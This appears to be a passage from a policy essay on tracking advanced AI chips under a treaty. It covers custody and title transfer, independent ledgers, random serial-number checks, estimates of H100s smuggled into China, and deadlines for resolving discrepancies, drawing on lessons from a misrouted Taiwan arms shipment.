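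Signing for custody should also be separate from the transfer of ownership. The DoW OIG notes that on recent arms flights to Taiwan, both sides complete the transfer of title before the aircraft leaves the United States. The new owner therefore takes title before seeing the goods.

Donald said that independent inventory tracking could have made up for the supply errors behind the Taiwan shipment. To track chips this way, the technical body would build its own record from factory data, seals and the tests at both ends.

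If owners entered their own declarations, the central database that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would be no more independent than the second schedule at Minot. The US government's current records are a poor starting point. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these records show how many chips a company has received over time, rather than what it holds today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only a special category of approved foreign data centres has to keep such logs and report twice a year.

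The main drawback of a good ledger is that it would show each government where its rivals' computing power is, including chips at military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive facilities. This may be politically necessary, but a country that wanted to hide chips would presumably put them at those facilities.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials test the ledger by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Under a treaty, the technical body would need its own offices to receive the chips. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from abroad in time, but staff would need secure storage and training to spot swapped labels and replicas.

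The Air Force could not tell how many forward sections it should have. A treaty could avoid this problem for new chips by counting them at the factory and subtracting only those with a certificate of destruction. This is probably the most practical of the remedies because few companies make advanced chips.

A baseline is hard to establish for chips that already exist. Manufacturers' sales records show only who bought a chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, or more than 110,000 servers, about a thousand times the 114 servers in the shipping estimate. Perfect custody during the move would not reduce that uncertainty, so a baseline for existing chips would need an amnesty or a purchase scheme, and would still miss some of them.

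**Deadlines for discrepancies.** A recipient could have two days to report a wrong or missing chip, and the sender a week to explain it. Any discrepancy unresolved after a month would go to an inspector independent of both. In the Taiwan case, the US Army command took four and a half months to enter a follow-up in its system.

Deadlines are easy to set, but they reward people for closing cases rather than solving them. The Defense Logistics Agency nearly closed Taiwan's complaint by authorising disposal of goods it had not identified. It would help to require that whoever closes a case has seen the chip or its certificate of destruction. But this rule would leave many cases open for a long time, and a country could file thousands of trivial ones to embarrass a rival.
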